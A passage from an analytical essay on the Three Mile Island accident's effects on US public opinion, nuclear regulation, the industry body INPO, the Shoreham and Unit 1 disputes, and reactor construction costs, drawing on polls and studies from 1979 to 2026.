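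The most persuasive explanation is that Americans stopped thinking they needed nuclear power. The accident happened during a gasoline shortage, and people repeatedly ranked energy second only to inflation and the cost of living among the country's problems in polls that year. Bisconti (2021), in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, says that support for new plants did not drop until three years after the accident, and that energy had left the public agenda by 1982. She is a pollster with long ties to the nuclear industry, which would rather blame falling demand than fear of reactors. But Rankin and colleagues, working under a government contract, found something similar in one national survey. The belief that nuclear power was necessary to free the country from Arab oil predicted people's views of a local plant almost as strongly as their beliefs about safety did.

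Comparing 1979 with 2011 supports this explanation. In April 2011, 84 percent of Americans who thought nuclear plants very safe favored building more, but only 33 percent of those who thought them somewhat safe did. In the week after Three Mile Island, 52 percent of Americans favored building more, though only 21 percent thought the plants very safe. Even if that entire 21 percent favored building more and nobody who thought the plants unsafe did, about two-thirds of those who thought them somewhat safe must have been in favor. Americans with doubts about reactor safety were therefore much more willing to build reactors in 1979 than in 2011.

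This makes the recovery in the summer of 1979 harder to interpret. Drivers were waiting in long gasoline lines at the time, so the return to a 19-point lead may have had more to do with the shortage than with renewed confidence in reactors. Mitchell's polls could then understate how much the accident reduced support for nuclear power, because the perceived need for energy was keeping support up. When the shortage eased, doubts that the accident had created or deepened would have had more effect on opinion. This is plausible, but the polls cannot confirm it, because nearly all Americans had heard of the accident and there was no unaware group to compare them with.

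According to IEEE Spectrum, Rosa linked much of the change to another possible cause, the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, which could have made people more afraid of anything nuclear. The timing is weak evidence for this, since people also became less worried about oil over the same years. Under either explanation, Three Mile Island may have contributed to the drop in support in the early 1980s, but it cannot account for all of it.

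### What Chernobyl added

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, in by far the worst nuclear accident up to that time. ABC News and the *Washington Post* had already found 65 percent of Americans opposed to new plants in 1983 and 67 percent in 1985. But HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a review of polls in the Roper Center archives, says that a majority first opposed new plants after Chernobyl, at 62 percent, and Rosa's article also credits the accident with turning ambivalence into opposition. HuffPost presumably relies on a different question or pollster, and pollsters could differ widely. In 1976, Cambridge Reports found supporters ahead by 17 points, and Harris by 39.

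Polls by ABC News and the *Washington Post* show Chernobyl's effect most clearly because one was taken fifteen months before the explosion and two within a month after it. Opposition was 68 percent four days after the explosion, almost the same as in January 1985. It rose to 78 percent by May 19, as more became known, and was still 76 percent in March 1990. Chernobyl seems to have added about ten points to an existing majority. This doesn't fit either of the accounts credited to Rosa very well, since IEEE Spectrum reports that he found Chernobyl had little effect.

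Opposition to new plants rose 47 points, from about 31 percent just before Three Mile Island to 78 percent in May 1986. Seven of those points came by January 1980, 29 came over the next five years, after the direct shock of Three Mile Island had faded and before Chernobyl, and 11 came between January 1985 and May 1986. This breakdown is crude because it combines results from different pollsters and assumes that Three Mile Island had no delayed effects. Even so, it is wrong to treat the large majorities of the late 1980s as a measure of how much Three Mile Island alarmed people.

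Chernobyl's effect on opposition to local nuclear plants is harder to isolate. Gallup found that opposition rose from 60 percent in April 1979 to 73 percent in June 1986, but it asked nothing in between that would show how much of the rise came before the explosion. Support for cutting back operations until stricter rules were in place returned to 66 percent, the same level as just after Three Mile Island.

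The nuclear industry used Three Mile Island to reassure people about Chernobyl. Within a week of the Chernobyl explosion, it was running newspaper advertisements explaining that American plants had containment buildings and the Soviet plant did not, and that Three Mile Island's had kept the accident inside. Bisconti, who helped devise the messages, reports that 66 percent of Americans that May recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants. She also says that confidence in the safety of nuclear plants rose. A contained accident could thus serve as evidence that containment works, much as the inoculation hypothesis would predict. But opposition to new plants still rose by ten points, and by 1991 the share who recalled the difference had fallen to 43 percent.

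### From Fukushima to 2026

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Five weeks later, ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 64 percent of Americans opposed new plants, up from 53 percent in 2008. Strong opposition had doubled, from 23 to 47 percent. But total opposition had also been 64 percent in June 2005, when there had been no recent disaster.

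Answers to other questions changed less. Gallup's *Majority of Americans Say Nuclear Power Plants in U.S. Are Safe* (2011) reports that in the days after the tsunami, seven in ten Americans were more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the US. Two weeks after it, though, 58 percent said American plants were safe, compared with 56 percent who had said so of nuclear plants in general in 2009. A year later, Gallup saw no long-term effect on attitudes. But researchers who have surveyed the US public every year since 2006 found that support for traditional nuclear technology fell significantly after Fukushima, according to Innovation News Network.

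Much of the apparent recovery in support for nuclear energy in the early 1990s could come from a change in the question. In 1990, ABC News and the *Washington Post* found 22 percent in favor of new plants. In 1994, Gallup found 57 percent in favor of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, which is the question in its longest current series. People can accept existing reactors without wanting new ones. In March 1999, a poll that Rosa cites found only 26 percent in favor of building more plants. IEEE Spectrum gives a range of 46 to 52 percent for polls from that year onward.

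In Gallup's own polls, support for nuclear energy peaked at 62 percent in 2010, fell to 44 percent in 2016 and was 49 percent in 2019, the fortieth anniversary of Three Mile Island. Gallup (2019) attributes the swings mainly to energy prices, because support rose when oil was expensive and fell when oil and gas were cheap. Gallup inferred this from the timing, but it is consistent with what happened after 1979. In the 2019 poll, slightly more people called nuclear plants unsafe than safe (49 to 47 percent), for the first time in the ten years that Gallup had asked.

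Support has since grown again. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts it at 61 percent in March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59 percent favored more nuclear plants that same spring, up from 43 percent in 2020. Bisconti (2025), in *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, reports 72 percent in favor, but her figures for and against add up to 100, so they include no one without an opinion.

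Two polls from March 2026 show rising support for nuclear power. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share who want the federal government to encourage nuclear power rose from 42 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 32 to 38 percent among Democrats between 2022 and 2026.

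Local opposition has lasted longer. In 2026, 53 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area and 45 percent favored one (Gallup, 2026). Opposition was higher in 2001, at 63 percent, but a majority is still opposed, as in October 1978. Women remain much more likely than men to oppose a local plant, at two-thirds compared with 38 percent.

### What lasted

Few Americans were probably as afraid of Three Mile Island during the 1980s as people near the plant were on the Saturday of the hydrogen bubble scare. In the first weeks, 41 percent of the country said they were deeply disturbed by the accident, and 12 percent were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. Later pollsters did not repeat these questions, so nobody knows how quickly the fear subsided. For the country as a whole, "lasting alarm" has to mean something weaker, such as a continued willingness to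 oppose reactors because they might fail.

The evidence for this weaker kind of alarm is better. Rankin and colleagues found that opponents of nuclear power volunteered safety reasons most often, and reactor accidents above all. Safety was still the most common reason opponents gave Pew Research Center in 2025, at 44 percent. Rosa notes that some two decades after the accident, people still mentioned Three Mile Island when psychologists asked what came to mind about nuclear power. The accident gave people a lasting reason to object, but how many objected depended heavily on whether they thought the country needed the electricity.

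Even Mitchell's mild reading of the evidence counts against the inoculation hypothesis. Support for new plants stayed below its earlier level for at least two years, despite an energy shortage that should have raised it. The drop was moderate and might have been temporary if nothing else had changed. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that, abroad, support shifted much more in some countries than in others.

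### People who lived near the plant

Alarm in the stronger sense lasted longest near Three Mile Island. Andrew Baum and his colleagues compared a few dozen residents of the area with people who lived near an undamaged nuclear plant, near a coal-fired plant, or near no power plant. More than a year after the accident, the Three Mile Island residents reported more symptoms of stress, did worse on tasks that required concentration, and had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine. The differences were mostly too small to count as illness, and the study included too few people to estimate reliably how common the problem was.

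Evelyn Bromet and her colleagues studied mothers of young children, who had more reason to worry, and compared them with mothers near another nuclear plant in western Pennsylvania. The mothers near Three Mile Island had more anxiety and depression in the year after the accident. Over ten years of follow-up with some of them, most had low levels of distress throughout, but a substantial minority remained distressed. Some mothers anywhere would remain distressed for a decade, so the accident may not explain all of these cases. Peter Houts and his colleagues surveyed households by telephone and found that distress fell quickly for most people but persisted in a minority into 1980.

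House prices provide a test that does not depend on what people tell interviewers. If buyers had become afraid of the area, prices should have fallen. The economist Jon Nelson examined home sales near the plant before and after the accident and found no measurable fall. His data ended soon after the accident, so they could not show a slow decline. Prices also reflect what buyers would pay, and the buyers may have worried less than the neighbors they replaced. Firebaugh reports that residents near other American reactors supported nuclear power more than the general public did, both before and after the accident. They valued the taxes the plants paid and had more confidence in the plants' safety.

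## Which rules and institutions did the accident create, and why did they last?

Support for new reactors had partly recovered by January 1980, but most of the rules the accident prompted took effect after that. Many still apply, although few Americans now think often about Three Mile Island. The lasting changes came from decisions officials and utility executives made within about eighteen months of the accident.

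### The policy window of 1979 and 1980

Governments often ignore a problem for years and then act on it suddenly. To explain this, the political scientist John Kingdon argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that major change becomes possible when officials recognize a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favorable. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly.

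Before 1979, the NRC had warnings and some possible remedies, but little sense of urgency. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that also designed Three Mile Island's. An operator closed a backup valve in time to prevent an accident. The same year, according to Walker, an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators about the water around the core. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both received drafts, but neither pursued the matter. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal agencies for Congress, had also found many of the weaknesses that investigators identified after the accident, according to GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*.

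The accident made these weaknesses impossible to ignore and changed the politics of nuclear power. The two U.S. congressional committees that oversaw nuclear safety held their first joint hearing to discuss the Kemeny Commission's report. President Carter's advisers worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown would use antinuclear feeling against him in the 1980 election.

But Carter also faced an oil crisis. In his response to the report, he cited the upheaval in Iran and said that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day (Carter 1979, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*). He called nuclear power a last resort, but one the country could not abandon. The politics therefore favored making reactors safer much more than stopping them.

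### What the Kemeny Commission asked for, and what it did not get

The commission made 44 recommendations, and the White House endorsed 38. A proposed moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission. The NRC had already suspended new licenses while it worked out its response, and Carter asked it to finish within six months.

Proposals that built on existing work moved quickly. The NRC had begun stationing inspectors at plants in 1977, and Carter told it to speed up the program and put one at every site. He also gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsibility for emergency planning outside the plants.

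The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC was too poorly managed to ensure safety, and its most controversial proposal was to replace the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. White House advisers replied that one administrator would make regulation more political, and that nobody important in Congress supported the idea. Four of the five commissioners also opposed it, according to the NRC's ten-year review, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989). Carter strengthened the chairman's powers instead. The Senate passed a bill for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act on it.

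Two other proposals would have affected the public near reactors more directly:

- **Remote sites.** The commission wanted new plants built as far from population centers as feasible. The NRC concluded that its existing rules already produced suitable sites, and it suspended work on a new one.
- **Potassium iodide.** This drug keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. The commission wanted regional stocks for the public as well as for workers. The NRC agreed only in the case of emergency workers and people in institutions, and it issued guidance recommending stocks for them. In 1985 federal policy left the decision about the general public to the states. In 2001 the NRC began requiring states to consider stocks for the public.

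Carter created an independent committee to monitor nuclear safety, as the commission had asked. The government abolished the committee after it issued a report on reactor licensing in July 1981. The committee existed by executive order and had no part in licensing or running reactors, so abolishing it did not interrupt that work.

### The NRC's Action Plan

In 1980, the NRC combined the investigations' recommendations in its *Action Plan* (NUREG-0660). A second document that year, NUREG-0737, listed the items the commissioners had approved for operating reactors and for plants seeking an operating license. Many of the requirements addressed specific failures at Three Mile Island.

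| Failure in 1979 | Change that followed |
|---|---|
| The control panel showed the command sent to the relief valve | A direct indication of the valve's position |
| Operators could not tell how much water was in the vessel | Instruments to detect falling coolant and poor cooling |
| Operators had little training for an unfamiliar accident | More simulator training, lessons in heat transfer and fluid flow, and a higher passing grade |
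| Gas collected at the top of the reactor | Vents in the reactor's cooling system |
| NRC headquarters had trouble reaching the plant | A dedicated telephone line from every plant |
| Nobody acted on the warning from Davis-Besse | An NRC office to analyze operating experience |

Control rooms took longer to change. Every plant owner had to work out what operators would need to know and do in an emergency, compare that with the existing panels, and propose corrections. Owners also had to install a display that showed the most important safety readings together. In 1989, ten years after the accident, the NRC reported that the improvements were "well under way".

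By then, the requirements no longer depended on public attention. Owners had to meet them to obtain or keep a license, inspectors checked whether they did, and training departments had organized their work around them. The NRC also grew more cautious about adding rules. In 1981 it created a committee to review proposed requirements for the whole industry, and it later tightened the rule on when it could order changes to existing plants. These limits slowed new regulation but left in place the requirements the NRC had imposed while public attention was high.

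### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission, formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, said that meeting government rules would not guarantee safety, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utility executives had already decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of two hundred.

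INPO sends teams to inspect plants and rates the plants against its standards. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face peers who know about it, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". INPO also accredits operator training programs.

Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good ratings. Three Mile Island's owner had only $300 million in property insurance for a clean-up that eventually cost about $1 billion. In 1982 the NRC began requiring owners to buy as much property insurance as they could get, and in 1987 it set the amount at $1.06 billion for each site. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that utilities founded after the accident, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. It also requires its members to belong to INPO,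 so a utility that left INPO would have trouble staying insured.

In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, routinely slept on duty. It shut the plant for two years. INPO pressed the utility's board to replace its top executives, and the board did so. A government regulator would have found it harder to demand such a change.

The utilities paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) out of self-interest. They wanted to keep the Nuclear Regulatory Commission out of their management and understood that an accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others. Fear of another public reaction was enough to keep them paying after the first had faded. INPO's secrecy remains a weakness because outsiders cannot easily check whether the institute is too lenient.

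### Did reactors become safer?

American plants became much more reliable. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate if it always ran at full power. In *Public opinion has changed. So has nuclear power*, Blake (2011) reports that the median rose from the low 60s before the accident to about 90 percent over two decades. Blake, an editor at a nuclear trade magazine, counted only reactors that were still operating in 2010, so the closure of weak plants cannot explain the rise, but his figures may leave out plants that never improved.

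An owner could raise a reactor's output by skipping maintenance, so reliability is an imperfect measure of safety. More direct measures also improved after the mid-1980s, according to Walker. Reactors had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, safety systems failed less often, and workers received less radiation. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the reforms, because they applied to every plant and left no unreformed group for comparison. Blake gives part of the credit to reactor sales in the late 1990s, when companies that understood reactors bought them from companies that did not. Serious lapses also continued. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had recently allowed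 the owner to postpone an inspection.

The reforms probably did help. Better instruments and training addressed the errors that had turned a stuck valve into a meltdown, and several independent indicators improved. The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence, because meltdowns were already rare.

### How a rule outlived the alarm: Shoreham

The officials who considered evacuating people around Three Mile Island had no adequate plans for it. In July 1979 the NRC began writing a rule to require such plans. It settled on two zones around each plant, one of about 10 miles where people might be exposed directly to radiation, and one of about 50 miles where food might become contaminated.

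Only state and local governments could order evacuations and direct the traffic. If a plant needed their plans to get a license, they could block the license by refusing to plan. The nuclear industry and many members of Congress recognized this immediately. Three times that July, the Senate considered letting the federal government write plans for states that refused. It narrowly voted no each time, on the ground that planning was the states' business. When the NRC issued its rule in August 1980, it acknowledged that state and local governments could use the rule to keep a plant closed, but said it expected them to cooperate.

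The rule thus created a veto point, a step at which an opponent can stop or delay a project. Suffolk County, New York, used it against Shoreham, a reactor that the Long Island Lighting Company was finishing on the island's north shore. In February 1983 the county legislature decided that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident and refused to adopt one. Long Island is narrow, and people east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to get away. The county's experts also pointed to the evacuation shadow at Three Mile Island. If Long Islanders outside the danger area left too, they would fill the roads that people near the reactor needed. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

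The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but a state court ruled that the company had no authority to take over police powers. The federal government spent years trying to remove the veto. In 1987 the NRC decided to consider a utility's plan where local governments would not cooperate, and to assume that in a real emergency local officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow that plan. This assumption became known as the "realism" doctrine. In 1988 President Reagan ordered FEMA to help fill any gaps.

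The NRC gave Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant over to the state for closure, in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and had run only in low-power tests.

The planning rule was one of several causes of Shoreham's defeat. The plant was far over budget, its customers dreaded the bill, and Chernobyl hardened opposition in 1986. The rule didn't stop the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, which was licensed in 1990 and went into operation even though Massachusetts refused to plan for its towns inside the ten-mile zone. But at Shoreham, the rule gave Suffolk County several years in which the other pressures could grow. The county needed a local majority and a rule that made its consent matter, but it didn't need to keep the whole country afraid of reactors.

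### The clean-up and the dispute over Unit 1

People near Three Mile Island had no such veto over the station's other reactor, Unit 1, which was undamaged and had been shut for refueling when the accident happened. The NRC ordered it to stay shut. Its owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), the parent company of Met Ed, badly needed the income from restarting it.

The clean-up of Unit 2 kept residents angry. Before people could work for long inside the containment building, Met Ed had to get rid of radioactive krypton gas, and the NRC thought the safest way was to release it slowly into the air. About 500 people packed a public meeting in Middletown in March 1980, and some shouted "murderer" and "liar" at NRC staff. Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, for a second opinion. It agreed that the radiation would not be a serious hazard, but warned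 that the release would cause more stress. The company vented the gas over 15 days that summer with little protest.

The dispute over the plant's contaminated water lasted longer. The city of Lancaster, which takes its water from the Susquehanna, sued to stop the plant from discharging it into the river. A settlement in February 1980 effectively banned the discharge. The restriction still applied long after the crowds had left, and the operators eventually evaporated more than two million gallons of treated water instead of releasing it.

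In a nonbinding referendum in May 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting Unit 1 by about two to one. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy, had already argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm a restart would do to people who had lived through the accident. The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. A federal appeals court agreed with the group in January 1982, which seemed to give residents' fear legal force.

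The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, so fear alone gave the residents no legal means of stopping the reactor. The Court accepted that the distress could be real and could damage health, but held that the law covers only effects closely tied to a change in the physical environment. This harm would come from living with the risk of an accident, and a risk is not itself a physical change. The Court also worried that agencies would be unable to tell genuine psychological harm from disagreement with a policy.

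The company's own misconduct did more to delay the restart than its opponents could. Two shift supervisors at Unit 1 cheated on their licensing exams in 1981, and investigators found more cheating on other tests. Met Ed also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false results from leak tests done at Unit 2 before the accident. Opponents could argue that the owner was unfit to run a reactor, an argument the NRC did have to consider.

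GPU replaced the managers most responsible, and in May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow Unit 1 to restart. The reactor returned to service in October, after the Supreme Court declined to block the restart. Only about 50 people came to protest. Unit 1 had been idle for more than six years, although the accident had not damaged it.

### Closure, reopening and a new round of reform

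Unit 1 then ran for 34 years. It closed in September 2019 after years of losses, which MPR News' *Remembering a nuclear moment of presidential leadership* (2019) had reported that spring. The reactor could not compete with electricity from natural gas, which had become cheap.

Demand for electricity made the Three Mile Island plant valuable enough to repair. In September 2024 its present owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would reopen the Unit 1 reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft would buy the power for 20 years to match the consumption of its data centers. Constellation first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028 and later moved the target up to 2027.

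The federal government began to loosen nuclear regulation at about the same time. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission had made almost the opposite complaint, that the agency sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

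President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on each application for a new reactor. The order directed the agency to reconsider the assumption, used in the official estimates for Three Mile Island, that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk of cancer. The Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen the NRC's independent panel of reactor experts, but the order cut it to the minimum the law allows.

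Since 2023, developers of small reactors have been able to seek an emergency planning zone that ends at the plant's fence if they can show that an accident would do little harm beyond it. Existing large reactors kept the ten-mile zone. However, the 2025 order called for a revision of the NRC's regulations as a whole, with proposals due by February 2026 and final rules by November. That put the requirements adopted after Three Mile Island up for review.

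## Did the accident stop nuclear construction in the United States?

Many supporters of nuclear power believe the response to the accident ended reactor construction in the United States. According to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an essay from the pro-nuclear think tank Breakthrough Institute, costs and delays rose sharply at the plants then under construction, so the country stopped building reactors. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) say the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

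If the accident stopped nuclear construction, it changed the country far more than the moderate shift in the polls suggests, even though it was contained. But if utilities had already given up on new reactors, the halt in construction is poor evidence of public alarm, and the case against the inoculation hypothesis should not rest on it.

### Orders and cancellations

A utility had to order a reactor from a manufacturer, get a construction permit from federal regulators, and then get a license to run the finished plant at full power. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives yearly counts for each step.

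| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Full-power licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
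| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1987 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Reactor orders had already fallen from 42 in 1973 to two in 1978, the year before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. By the time of the accident, utilities had gone more than five years without placing an order that would lead to a working plant, and they would not place another until this century.

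Utilities canceled 124 reactor orders in all, 53 of them (43 percent) before 1979. *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) puts the share canceled before the accident at 40 percent. From 1975 to 1978, utilities canceled 37 reactors and ordered 13.

The U.S. fleet also kept growing after the accident, from 69 licensed reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990, and its electricity output more than doubled. Poberejsky and Gex start from a goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but American utilities had ordered only 259 reactors and had already canceled a fifth of them.

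### Why utilities had stopped ordering

Nuclear construction declined mainly because utilities had ordered too many power plants. Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s. At that rate it doubles in ten years, which is about as long as a utility needed to plan and build a reactor. Growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and by the late 1970s it was about 3 percent a year, which adds only 34 percent in ten years. A utility that had planned for demand to double therefore needed only about a third of the extra capacity.

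Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand. Koomey and Hultman calculate that this reserve reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. Utilities reacted quickly. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, they postponed about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because money was short and they expected less demand.

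Federal auditors came to a similar view soon after the accident. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) gives five main reasons why utilities were canceling or delaying plants of all kinds, in this order: slower growth in demand, trouble raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations* likewise attributes past cancellations to problems with demand, finance and regulation.

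Reactors had also become much more expensive before the accident. Economists usually compare their "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it instantly and so paid no interest during construction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that overnight costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that started construction from 1967 onward and were finished before the accident.

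Some of that increase came from regulation. *Can America Build Nuclear Again* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, in which the number of federal guides on how to design and build reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced regulators to rewrite their rules and affected 88 reactors. The industry added to the increase by scaling up reactors before it had much experience with smaller ones, and by starting construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.

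By 1978 these problems were plain enough that Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a history of the industry subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*. That year Congress passed a law that helped independent companies sell electricity to utilities. Reactors were unattractive to investors in those companies because the investors, rather than a utility's customers, would bear the losses if a plant ran over budget.

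Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, too late to explain why reactor orders had dried up by 1978. But the high rates raised borrowing costs for utilities with half-built reactors just as the NRC was writing its new requirements, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

### What the accident added

The NRC paused licensing after the accident. It issued no operating licenses in 1979, even for low-power testing, and only two full-power licenses in 1980, compared with an average of about four a year from 1975 to 1978. The average was below three a year from 1979 to 1983, then rose to seven from 1984 to 1987 as delayed plants were completed. Many reactors started late because of the pause and the new requirements but were not cancelled.

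Owners of plants under construction had more to lose than owners of running plants. The owner of a running reactor could install new instruments during a planned shutdown and sell electricity the rest of the time. The owner of an unfinished plant had to redo drawings, alter completed work and document the changes for inspectors, with no income from the plant until it was finished.

Delay was expensive even when it added no work. A utility that spends $1 billion evenly over six years and pays 10 percent interest owes about $1.35 billion when the plant opens. If the same work takes twelve years, the utility owes about $1.87 billion, and the interest more than doubles.

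But the accident caused only part of the delay. Some utilities slowed construction because they had plenty of spare capacity and did not need a new plant yet. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, argued in January 1980 that weak and unpredictable growth in demand made it hard to justify projects as slow and costly as reactors. Koomey and Hultman consider this one of the most important causes of longer construction times and higher costs.

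### The dispute over costs

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the best-known evidence that the accident had a large effect. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, says that costs and construction times "explode" for American plants that were under construction during the accident. According to Pielke, the median overnight cost of these plants was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

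In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what a reactor costs. They also say that the French figures are too low, that South Korea, the only country with falling costs in the modern era, supplied unaudited figures, and that Lovering and her colleagues had not released their data. The Breakthrough Institute's summary now links to the data.

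Most of these objections concern whether nuclear power always gets more expensive, and they do little to weaken the evidence about Three Mile Island. Leaving out interest makes the accident's effect on costs look smaller, because American plants took much longer to build if they were finished after the accident. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, through both regulation and longer construction, and mainly warn against exaggerating its importance.

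Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, split government cost estimates for one standard type of reactor into 61 items and calculated how much each contributed to the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. Costs rose steeply even though the reactor design stayed the same. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings at the site, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The government database lists many causes, including a large increase in safety rules, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

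Workers also became less productive. From 1976 to 1987, the steel they installed per hour of labor fell by 40 percent, and the concrete by half. Eash-Gates and colleagues found an especially steep drop between 1979 and 1980, which is the best sign in their data that the accident disrupted construction. But interviews with workers suggest that much of the lost time had more ordinary causes. Craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or crews got in each other's way.

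Their estimate for regulation cannot show what share of the cost increase in the 1980s came from Three Mile Island. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise in the cost of containment buildings from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference with construction for safety reasons. But 80 percent of that rise came after 1987, when a new reactor design needed a much thicker steel shell. The direct cost of the containment building was also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

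### The reactors under construction in March 1979

The effect should be largest among reactors that were partly built when the accident happened. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Construction Activity 1988*, 91 reactors had construction permits but were not yet operating in 1979. The NRC issued no more construction permits that century, so every reactor it licensed between 1980 and 1996 came from this group.

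There were 51 of these reactors, including Shoreham, which the NRC licensed but which never ran commercially. Half of the 51 had full-power licenses by the end of 1985, and the last received its license in 1996. Of the other 40, utilities canceled 37 and suspended work on three. One of the three, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, entered service in 2016.

The five plants that began commercial operation in 1988 cost $17.8 billion, or about $3.6 billion each. Unfinished plants could be expensive too. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, describes a reactor in Washington State that its owners put on hold indefinitely after spending $2.1 billion and completing 60 percent of the work.

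A rise in costs that began before the accident probably explains part of the 2.8-fold difference in median cost, though Pielke attributes the whole difference to the NRC's response to the accident. Plants finished after the accident had generally started later than those finished before it, and costs had nearly tripled among the earlier plants alone. If costs had kept rising at that pace, most of the difference would have appeared without an accident. If they would otherwise have leveled off in 1979, the accident could be responsible for nearly all of it. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, but the data do not show where.

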